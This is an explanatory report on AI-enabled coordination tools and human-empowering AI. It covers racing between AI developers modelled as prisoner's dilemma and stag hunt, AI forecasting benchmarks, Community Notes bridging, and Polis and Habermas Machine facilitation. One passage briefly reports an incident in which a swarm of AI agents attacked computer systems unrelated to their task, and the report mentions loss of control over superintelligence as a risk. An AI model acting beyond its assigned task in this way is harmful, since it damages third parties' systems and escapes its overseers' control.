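# Coordination technology and human-empowering AI as routes to a coordinated civilisation: how the proposals work and whether they could arrive in time

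## What is being proposed, and the problem it answers

Coordination technology means tools that make it easier or safer for people and organisations to find, make and keep agreements. Human-empowering AI means AI designed to increase what people can understand, decide and do, rather than to act in their place. Some researchers want people to build both early and on purpose. Several of them work at Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as leading experts.

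Groups often end up with outcomes that none of their members wanted. Proponents argue that if AI made it much easier to notice a shared danger, agree on a response and stick to it, humanity might avoid destroying itself even before anyone knows how to build a safe superintelligence (a system that outdoes people at nearly everything). Their goal is a coordinated civilisation, a society that can notice shared dangers and act together against them without being ruled by a dictator or an AI.

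### Two developers, two payoff tables

In this example, two rival AI developers, Alder and Birch, can each develop their systems carefully, which takes longer, or race. Both would rather slow down together than race each other. Whether they can do so depends on what each would gain by racing while the other slows down. In the tables below, each pair of numbers gives Alder's payoff first and Birch's second, and higher is better.

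When the lone racer does best of all, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Birch is careful | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch is careful, Alder gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. Alder does better by racing whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch, so both race and get 1 each. They would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is a coordination failure, which is an outcome that everyone involved likes less than another they could have reached together.

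Under these payoffs, a deal between Alder and Birch needs enforcement, because trust does not help. If Alder were certain that Birch would be careful, Alder could safely race and collect 4 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make care the better choice whatever the other does, since a lone racer would net less than 3 and a racer facing another racer would net less than 0. If an inspector catches only half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 2 to have the same average effect.

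Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous enough to spoil the prize. Game theorists call the result a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare:

| | Birch is careful | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here, if Alder is sure that Birch will be careful, it has no reason to race, since care brings 4 and racing brings 3. But being careful alone brings 0, so Alder will race if it doubts Birch enough. If *p* is the chance that Birch will be careful, care is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so care is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes this kind of figure as a minimum trust threshold. It recommends changing the payoffs so that less trust is needed and giving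 the parties more reason to trust each other.

So in the stag hunt assurance is enough, but it has to be reliable. Even if Birch intends to race, it gains when Alder is careful (3 rather than 2), so it has good reason to praise caution in public. A rival's praise for caution is therefore weak evidence of what it will do under either set of payoffs, and some way of checking is useful in both.

Researchers disagree about which game best describes the AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that advocates of racing rely on the prisoner's dilemma, and rejects that model, arguing that racing raises the risks for the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a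 similar case about states. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then a race towards it also risks war between great powers and loss of control over the system. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits them with recasting the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

The central question is how much danger a racer brings on itself, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how that danger changes behaviour. Each of two firms sets its speed of development at every moment, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk does not shrink as the gap widens. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern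 of behaviour from which neither firm would gain by departing alone. At intermediate risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria, which resembles the stag hunt. At high risk, holding back is the only equilibrium, so the firms restrain themselves out of self-interest, without needing a treaty.

Unlike the tables, the model allows for companies moving many times and punishing each other later, as real ones can. Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat of a future race can support restraint now. But if risk is low enough, and a further condition on how heavily firms discount the future is met, two firms that start level with safety race forever in every equilibrium, even when they can make such threats. Faster safety research favours restraint but doesn't guarantee it. Where risk grows linearly with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms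 can. These results are theorems about a stylised market, and nobody has measured the payoffs in the real one.

### Why the deal does not happen by itself

Something close to the Alder and Birch story happened in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and a lack of tools for slowing down together. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday. A voluntary accord at the White House followed on 29 September. By early December there was still no new law and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's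 *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Companies that say they want the same thing have not managed to make a binding commitment to it. Four obstacles help explain why, and different tools address each one.

**Missing or disputed facts.** Alder and Birch may not agree about which table describes their situation. If Birch thinks the danger is slight, it sees a 4 where Alder sees a 3, and reassurance from Alder will not change its choice. The evidence so far allows for such disagreement. Amodei was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, but he admits that it is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. People also dispute each other's motives. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's later proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford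 but start-ups can't. Tools for this obstacle trace claims to their sources, track who has been right, and make forecasts. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that a forecasting system with a strong enough record could bring rivals to agree on what to expect.

**Transaction costs** are the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing a deal, and they can exceed what the deal is worth. A deal to slow down needs specific terms. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei asked for a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to train its successors, while the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Somebody has to work out how the waiting period and the capability limits fit together. Negotiation gets harder as more developers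 join, because each pair may have its own dispute, and two developers form one pair while six form fifteen. Some useful forms of coordination between companies are also, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging" without government support. Software that introduces likely partners, runs discussions, drafts bargains and settles disputes cheaply would lower the other costs, but it cannot by itself make an unlawful agreement lawful.

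**Private information about what each side would accept.** Suppose Birch is behind and wants computing time from Alder in return for pausing. Birch would accept $2 billion worth and Alder would give up to $5 billion, so any amount in between leaves both better off. But Birch has reason to demand $6 billion and Alder to offer $1 billion. Neither can tell whether the other's figure is a bluff or a real limit, so talks may collapse even though a deal was possible. The proposed tool is a neutral mediator, a system trusted by all sides that receives private information and proposes deals without revealing it. According to Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, known impossibility theorems imply that parties will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator, so the designers aim to make such occasions rare or hard to spot.

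**Promises that do not bind.** With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, Alder's promise to be careful is worthless unless it is a credible commitment, meaning one that others have reason to believe because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. That requires a way to detect a breach and a penalty for it. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm's internal progress stays hidden until release, a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Amodei's remedy is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Machines might do the same job while leaking less information, by checking a developer's records and reporting only whether it kept its promise. The proposed penalties rely on automated arbitration and on escrow, in which a third party holds money until the parties have done what they agreed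 to do.

Removing only one of these obstacles may not change the outcome. Perfect negotiating software could give Alder and Birch a treaty in minutes, but with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and no enforcement, both would break it. Likewise, a flawless inspection system would not help if the two never agreed on terms.

### The two families and the list of tools

Forethought gives the most specific inventory of coordination technology. It uses "defense-favoured" in its title to show a preference for versions that help people protect themselves more than they help those who would harm them. The same tools could also help a price-fixing ring. Forethought describes six tools, ordered roughly from most to least achievable with present technology, and two supporting tools, which are in the last rows of the table below. The right-hand column sorts the tools by the four obstacles, which is this report's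 classification rather than Forethought's.

| Tool | What it would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview 3 to 300 people separately, map where they agree, and revise a proposal until it has broad backing | Transaction costs |
| Automated negotiation | Let AI delegates bargain for their principals through a neutral mediator | Private information; transaction costs |
| Arbitrarily easy arbitration | Settle disputes quickly through an AI adjudicator, with appeal to humans and automatic payment from escrow | Promises that do not bind; transaction costs |
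| Background networking | Search continuously for people who would gain from dealing with each other | Transaction costs |
| Structured transparency for democratic oversight | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records without publishing the records | Missing or disputed facts |
| Confidential monitoring and verification | Have an AI auditor answer agreed questions about one party's data, then delete the data | Promises that do not bind |
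| AI delegates and preference elicitation (supporting) | Learn what a person or group wants, and act on it | Transaction costs |
| Charter tech (supporting) | Predict how a proposed set of rules would play out and where someone could exploit it | Missing or disputed facts |

None of the six would show Alder and Birch how dangerous their race is. Forethought covers that elsewhere in the same series, under shared knowledge and "strategic awareness", which includes forecasting and scenario planning.

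Proposals for human-empowering AI start with the individual user. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) calls its examples "angels-on-the-shoulder": recommendation systems that optimise for what people will later endorse rather than what holds their attention, lessons tailored to the learner, briefings that gather the facts before a decision, coaching that helps someone think through a hard situation, and a background warning when the user is about to do something they would regret. OpenAI has expressed a similar ambition. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, opens with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment", though that statement is far from a design.

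The two approaches differ in practice in who has to take part. Birch's chief executive can use a better briefing tomorrow whether or not anyone at Alder does, but an arbitrator is no use to Birch until Alder accepts its rulings. But if the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, a better-informed executive will see more clearly that racing is in the company's interest. Empowering individuals can correct a mistaken belief about the danger or reveal a better option that everyone had overlooked, but it does not remove an incentive they have understood correctly.

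The families overlap in the AI delegate, a system that negotiates or acts for one person or group, called its principal. In Forethought's sketch, the delegate reads the background documents, asks its principal about the points it is least sure of, negotiates, then returns with a proposal and explains what it would take to get more. This makes bargaining between parties easier and gives the principal negotiating skill and stamina that few people have. A delegate that signed deals without first returning to its principal would still be coordination technology, but it would hardly count as human-empowering, because the principal would understand and decide less.

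### Where the idea comes from

The economic half of the argument predates AI. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets work so well, and answered that using a market takes time and money. In 1960 he turned to disputes in which one party's business harms another's. He argued that if bargaining were free and everyone knew who held which right, the parties would reach an efficient settlement whoever held it. Bargaining is not free, so many such settlements never happen. Proponents of coordination technology in effect propose to move the world closer to Coase's imaginary case by reducing the time and money that bargaining takes.

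In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities kept agreements to share pastures, forests and irrigation water. They had managed these resources for generations, some for centuries, without selling them off or handing them to the state. The durable arrangements shared several features, including monitors who answered to the users, penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences, and cheap local ways of settling disputes. Forethought's list also includes monitoring, penalties and arbitration. But Ostrom's villagers could often see how many cattle a neighbour was grazing. AI developers are also few in number, but they work in secret and change what they are doing every few months. The case for software therefore depends on whether it can show developers what the others are doing, as living close together did for the villagers.

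*Welcome New Players*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes work on emerging technologies, describes civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence that combines the efforts of people and institutions through voluntary cooperation. It recommends extending that framework to AI systems as they arrive, with checks and balances like those of the US constitution, rather than building one supreme AI and hoping that its values are good. It also argues for this on strategic grounds, because if one power seems about to take over the world through AI, its rivals have a motive to strike before it can.

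Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who later wrote for Forethought, shifted the emphasis to choosing which AI applications to build. His *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* argues that if some answers about how to live are better than others, and people who reflect well tend to approach the better ones, then humanity mainly needs to reach a condition in which it governs itself reflectively. He therefore gave priority to automated negotiation, help with identifying wise actions, and AI witnesses trustworthy enough to vouch for a fact without revealing the secret information behind it. He gave personal assistants lower priority because he expected the market to supply them anyway. He also thought it safer to empower many people and let them decide together whether to hand over any control than to concentrate control in a single intelligence. The moral premise is contestable, but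 the list of tools does not depend on it, because someone who thinks ethics is only a matter of preference can still want Alder and Birch to avoid an outcome they both dislike.

In March 2025 Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob turned this into a programme. *AI Tools for Existential Security* sorts helpful applications into those that improve knowledge, those that enable coordination and those that target a particular risk, such as automated AI safety research. It argues that people can speed up their development instead of waiting for the market. In February 2026 Forethought began publishing design sketches that describe how each tool would work in enough detail for someone to start building it.

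If the tools work as hoped, rivals such as Alder and Birch would see the same dangers, find terms both could accept, and have sound reasons to believe each other's promises. If companies, governments and the public could all do this, they would form a coordinated civilisation, which on the most hopeful view would remove most of the catastrophic risk that people create for themselves.

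## Tools for shared facts and forecasts

Two sides can both want a deal and still fail to reach one because they disagree about what will happen without it. The standard account comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when fighting harms both. Since war destroys things of value, there should always be a settlement that gives each side at least what it expects from fighting.

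Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, the winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting. If both think the odds are even, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, and both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. If each instead believes it has a 0.7 probability of winning, each expects war to be worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, and no division of 100 gives both that much.

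| A's chance of winning, as A sees it | A's chance, as B sees it | Least A will accept | Most B will give A | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 60 | 40 | None |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 60 | 80 | 20 |

The room for a deal is the combined cost of fighting, 20, minus 100 times the gap between the two estimates. Any gap below 0.2 leaves some room, so the two states don't have to agree exactly. An estimate that both trust restores the full 20, whether it favours A or not, but it also affects who gets what. A gets between 40 and 60 if both accept 0.5, and between 60 and 80 if both accept 0.7. Each state therefore has a stake in which forecaster they use.

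Sensible leaders can hold such different estimates because some are wishful thinkers and some have analysts who draw different conclusions from the same complicated facts. Fearon sets both explanations aside as departures from strict rationality, because fully rational people with the same information should reach the same beliefs. He points instead to private information and the motive to misrepresent it. If A has a secret weapon, a forecaster working from public sources may estimate 0.5 when A knows that the answer is 0.7, and A will then turn down an even split that B considers fair. A can say that it is stronger than it looks, but it would also say so if it weren't. Better public forecasting can therefore correct wishful thinking and poor analysis, but it cannot reveal what one side is hiding.

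The same arithmetic applies to Alder and Birch if each expects to win the race.

### Forecasting by AI

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness describe a tool that would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine answers questions about the present. Forethought wants it to match superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Such a system works in four steps:

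1. **Question.** A user at Alder asks whether Birch is about to overtake them. The system turns this into something that a stranger could later mark right or wrong, such as whether Birch will release a model by 30 June 2027 that beats Alder's best on a named test.
2. **Evidence.** The system looks up how often similar things have happened, then searches for recent news and data.
3. **Probability.** One or more language models weigh the evidence and give a number, with reasons.
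4. **Scoring.** When the date arrives, someone records what happened and scores the forecast, which builds a track record and shows developers what to improve.

Most working AI forecasters are ordinary frontier models with a program that takes them through a long research process, as Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). For example, the start-up Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for information on each, and discards stale or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final forecast.

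The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because someone who believes 80% can expect 0.16 on average by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain. But a low score does not prove skill, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, anyone can score 0.0475 by answering 5% to everything. A score therefore needs a comparison, usually with expert humans.

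The best AI systems of 2026 have roughly caught up with those experts on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that covers statistical series and questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which includes a model run from October 2025, still showed superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

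*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the human scores in the comparison date from July 2024 and come from superforecasters who worked largely alone, although they normally discuss questions and update their answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids an old baseline by having professionals and bots forecast the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that its ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance and down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places. In a separate Metaculus competition that ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, though Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human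 entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

AI forecasts are also far cheaper and faster. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Metaculus now offers Autocast, a tool that will forecast almost any question a user types. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, the writer Richard Hanania describes using it to estimate the chance of war between the United States and China.

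How much these systems add to market prices is less clear. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the score they would have got by submitting that price unchanged. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the few that would look good by luck. Superforecasters did not demonstrably beat the price either, although they and Cassi's system came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on an index where always forecasting 50% earns 50. Those models lack the search tools of the best entrants, so their scores understate what AI can do without a market price. Still, Alder and Birch will mostly ask about things no market covers, where the ForecastBench results are less reassuring.

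Negotiators also need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if both sides accept a 90-day pause, but researchers have tested these less. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post by Alexander, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Alder is most likely to pause after seeing something alarming, so accidents might be more common after pauses than at other times even if pausing prevents accidents. The institute is testing whether AI can tell causation from correlation by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

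AI progress is hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasts gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one. Alexander reports two explanations. Forecasters may have made one large mistake that affected their answers to many related questions, or their usual method of starting from historical rates may work badly for AI. Either way, an AI forecaster's good record on elections and oil prices does not yet justify the same trust in its predictions of how soon Birch's systems will become dangerous.

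### Community Notes and bridging

Many disputes are about what has already happened. The most developed tool for these disputes is the system of notes on the social network X, formerly Twitter, which millions of people have seen. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Forethought would like to extend the idea to content everywhere.

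X does not simply count the votes. It uses bridging, which means ranking statements by the approval they get from people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval. The method dates from *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper that uses the programme's original name. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and the algorithm models each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

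- μ is a general term, the same for every rating.
- iᵤ is the rater term, which is high for people who rate generously.
- iₙ is the note term, which is high for notes that get better ratings than the other terms predict.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

The software searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without being told which side each rater is on. On X, the rater factor it finds closely matches the political divide between left and right. Only the note term counts towards publication. *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives the threshold as 0.40.

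In a simplified case, μ is 0.3, every rater term is 0, and left-wing and right-wing raters have factors of −1 and +1. Ninety left-wing raters find a note helpful and ten right-wing raters do not, so it has 90% approval. The formula fits these ratings perfectly with a note factor of −0.5 and a note term of 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. The viewpoint product accounts for the partisan split, which leaves the note term too low for X to show the note. Three quarters of each camp find another note helpful. Its ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so its factor is 0 and its note term is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. X shows this note despite its lower total approval.

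The software also pulls every note term towards zero, so a note needs enough ratings to overcome the pull. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) put the effective minimum at ten ratings in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

A high note term is evidence that people across camps agree, but both camps can share a mistake, and a true note will fail if one camp refuses to believe it. The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 and vaccines. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, cite research by Allen and colleagues, who judged 97% of the notes they examined on these subjects to be entirely accurate. They also cite Slaughter and colleagues, who measured a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Both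 reductions apply only to posts that got a note, and a note cannot undo earlier sharing.

Speed and coverage are therefore the weak points, and X is using AI to try to improve both. Since September 2025 it has let outside developers run programs that propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in about a year. In June 2026 their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, it was first 60% of the time. AI and human writers also each covered posts that the other missed. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones.

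An independent field test suggests that AI notes are at least as good as human ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes from the researchers' own AI writer on X with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, from November 2025 to January 2026. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Yet X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute much of this gap to timing. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Having fewer ratings pulled their scores more strongly towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes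 scored higher than the human ones.

SpaceXAI trains one of its note-writing models on past Community Notes data and filters drafts by how helpful raters are likely to find them. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting volunteers' time, but it selects for raters' approval, which is only a proxy for accuracy. As AI writes more of the notes, independent accuracy checks like Allen's become more important.

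### Scenarios and public records

A forecast gives a number for one outcome, but Alder would also like to know what could go wrong with a pause before proposing one. Forethought sketches a scenario planner for this purpose. The user describes a situation and a possible action, and the system fills in missing details and picks out the main actors. Language models then play those actors, while another model acts as game master and judges what each move leads to. The system repeats this hundreds of times, looks for patterns, and reports the likely outcomes and turning points.

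The weak part is the game master. If Birch cheats in 300 runs out of 400, that looks like a 75% chance of cheating, but all 400 runs depend on the same model's assumptions about how companies behave. More runs will make the figure steadier but won't correct errors in those assumptions. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, although developers can test the method on past events using models whose training data ends before those events. Forethought thinks the tool could still be useful for drawing attention to possibilities planners had missed.

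Its other sketch, automated open-source intelligence (OSINT), deals with the present. OSINT means working out what an organisation is doing from public material such as financial disclosures, company structures and past statements. The system would keep a database of facts and working hypotheses about people and organisations. It would compare each news story with the database, infer what the actors might want, and give the reader a short list of explanations with the evidence for each.

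One of Forethought's project ideas is a tool that would suit negotiators particularly well. When two parties make conflicting claims, it would show how strongly the evidence favours each and let readers enter their own starting beliefs. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely if one party broke a promise as if it kept it. A reader who began at 20% should move to 50%, and one who began at 80% should move to 94%. They still disagree, but by 44 points instead of 60, and they can see that the remaining gap comes from their starting beliefs.

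Some companies already sell such services. The British start-up Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But public records contain the least information about the most secretive organisations, and Forethought expects wider use of such tools to give them more reason to be selective about what they reveal. Filings can show an analyst how many chips Birch bought, but they are unlikely to show what its latest model did in testing last week.

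### Wrong answers and rival forecasters

Chatbots still get simpler facts wrong. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven major AI products. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 14% of October's answers about how and when to vote were wrong or outdated, and that about 6% contained an error that could mislead a voter. When asked how to vote in one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Such questions have a single correct answer on an official website, which makes them much easier than working out what a rival laboratory is doing.

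Results varied widely around the average. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, although the nonprofit says it got comparable results from the ordinary website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers. Published error rates like these let people choose a better tool.

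Deliberate manipulation may be harder to fix. Political campaigns now write material so that chatbots will find and repeat it. When the researchers asked about attacks on a candidate, the chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy sources. Alder and Birch would have the same motive to plant flattering material wherever a shared forecaster looks for evidence, and far more money to spend on it.

Rivals would also have to agree on whose forecaster to use. Forethought hopes that a strong track record would bring them to agree, but this depends on one system being visibly better than the rest. Suppose Alder's forecaster gives Alder a 70% chance of winning the race, Birch's gives Birch the same, and both forecasters have excellent records. The two companies are then back in the top row of the table. Governments could end up in this position too. A co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen told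 Hürriyet Daily News of a worry that Russia or China might have better systems. A government with that worry is unlikely to let a foreign system set the terms of a treaty.

Scoring the two forecasters against each other is slow because it takes many questions to separate skill from luck. If every event has even odds, and one forecaster correctly says 50% while the other says 60%, the better one gains only 0.01 Brier points per question on average, while luck moves the difference by about 0.10 on each. It takes around 400 independent questions before the average gap is twice its standard error. A ten-point error matters in the bargaining example because it shifts the acceptable terms by 10 out of 100.

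Past scores may also fail to settle the most important disputes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts to estimate long-term dangers to humanity, and the experts rated the danger from AI considerably higher than the superforecasters did. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, which gives little help in deciding which group to believe about AI.

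Alder and Birch could do better by looking for questions that will resolve within weeks and on which their forecasters disagree, then agreeing how much each answer will change the terms. They would have to agree before either knew which way the answers were going, since afterwards the loser would want a different test. But this works only if the forecasters expect different things in the near term. If both expect the same next six months and differ only about what comes after, no result in those months can favour either forecaster.

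## AI facilitation of group decisions

People who agree on the facts can still want different things. A town's residents may know exactly what a new data centre would cost the town and what it would earn, and still disagree over whether to allow it. A good facilitator listens to everyone, works out what most of them could accept, and puts it in words they recognise as their own. A facilitator can do this in an evening with ten people, but has no hope of doing it with ten thousand. Software can now do parts of the job. Polis, an open-source website for large public discussions, looks for common ground among statements that participants write, while the Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, writes new statements itself.

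### How Polis ranks statements

The organiser of a Polis discussion asks a question. Participants answer in short statements and vote on whether they agree with other people's. Nobody can vote on thousands of statements, so the software chooses which to show. According to Small and colleagues (2021), it favours statements that are new, could build consensus, or would help show where the voter stands.

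The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) explains how the software then estimates the missing votes, places everyone on a two-dimensional map so that people who vote alike sit close together, and divides the map into groups.

Polis then ranks the statements by bridging, as Community Notes does, but with a simpler formula:

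score = the product, over all groups, of (agree votes in the group + 1) ÷ (all votes in the group + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 are meant to stop a handful of votes from counting too much. A group with no votes counts as 50% in favour, and a group whose only vote is in favour counts as 67% rather than 100%.

In an imaginary town of 100 people, 70 tend to welcome a proposed data centre and 30 tend to oppose it. Everyone votes on four statements:

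| Statement | Agree, larger camp (of 70) | Agree, smaller camp (of 30) | Total | Polis score | Lowest approval in either camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the data centre | 68 | 3 | 71 | 0.12 | 10% |
| Allow it if the owner pays for new power lines | 46 | 20 | 66 | 0.43 | 66% |
| Allow it at half the size | 42 | 18 | 60 | 0.35 | 60% |
| Wait a year and study the water supply | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.42 | 43% |

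The first statement is the most popular, but it scores only (69 ÷ 72) × (4 ÷ 32) = 0.12 because the smaller camp rejects it. The second has fewer supporters but ranks first, with a score of (47 ÷ 72) × (21 ÷ 32) = 0.43.

The last column shows the rule used by the commercial platform Remesh, which ranks a statement by its lowest approval in any group. Its organisers usually name the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. The two rules rank the bottom two statements in opposite orders. Both statements have 60 supporters, but Polis ranks waiting a year above the half-size plan, even though most of the larger camp does not support waiting. Blair and colleagues explain that multiplying favours statements with many pairs of supporters from opposite camps. Waiting a year has 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs, and the half-size plan has 42 × 18 = 756.

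Both rules give small groups a lot of power. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) concedes that the Remesh rule ignores the size of groups and lets the group that agrees least decide the result. Polis deliberately gives small groups a milder form of this power to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Such power suits an agreement between AI developers, where any company that refuses to join can make the deal fail, but it suits a town less well if five determined people can block a plan that everyone else wants.

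A harder problem is that the scores depend on how the software groups people. If the town also divides into homeowners and renters, and both camps include many of each, a statement can score well in both camps even though most renters oppose it. Blair and colleagues propose treating each of the other statements as a possible dividing line. They measure how well a statement does among people who approved of the other statement and among those who didn't, then average the results over all the other statements. On real votes, including some from Polis discussions, their scores held up much better than Polis's when many votes were missing.

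### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only find common ground that somebody has already put into words. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, described a system that writes the words itself. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like a mediator who sees each party privately and then makes a proposal:

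1. About five people each spend five minutes writing what they think about a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the winners. The rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
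5. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves, and write private criticisms of the one that wins.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group ranks those.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. Steps 3 and 4 amount to a simulated election. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that this election had the largest effect on how strongly people endorsed the result.

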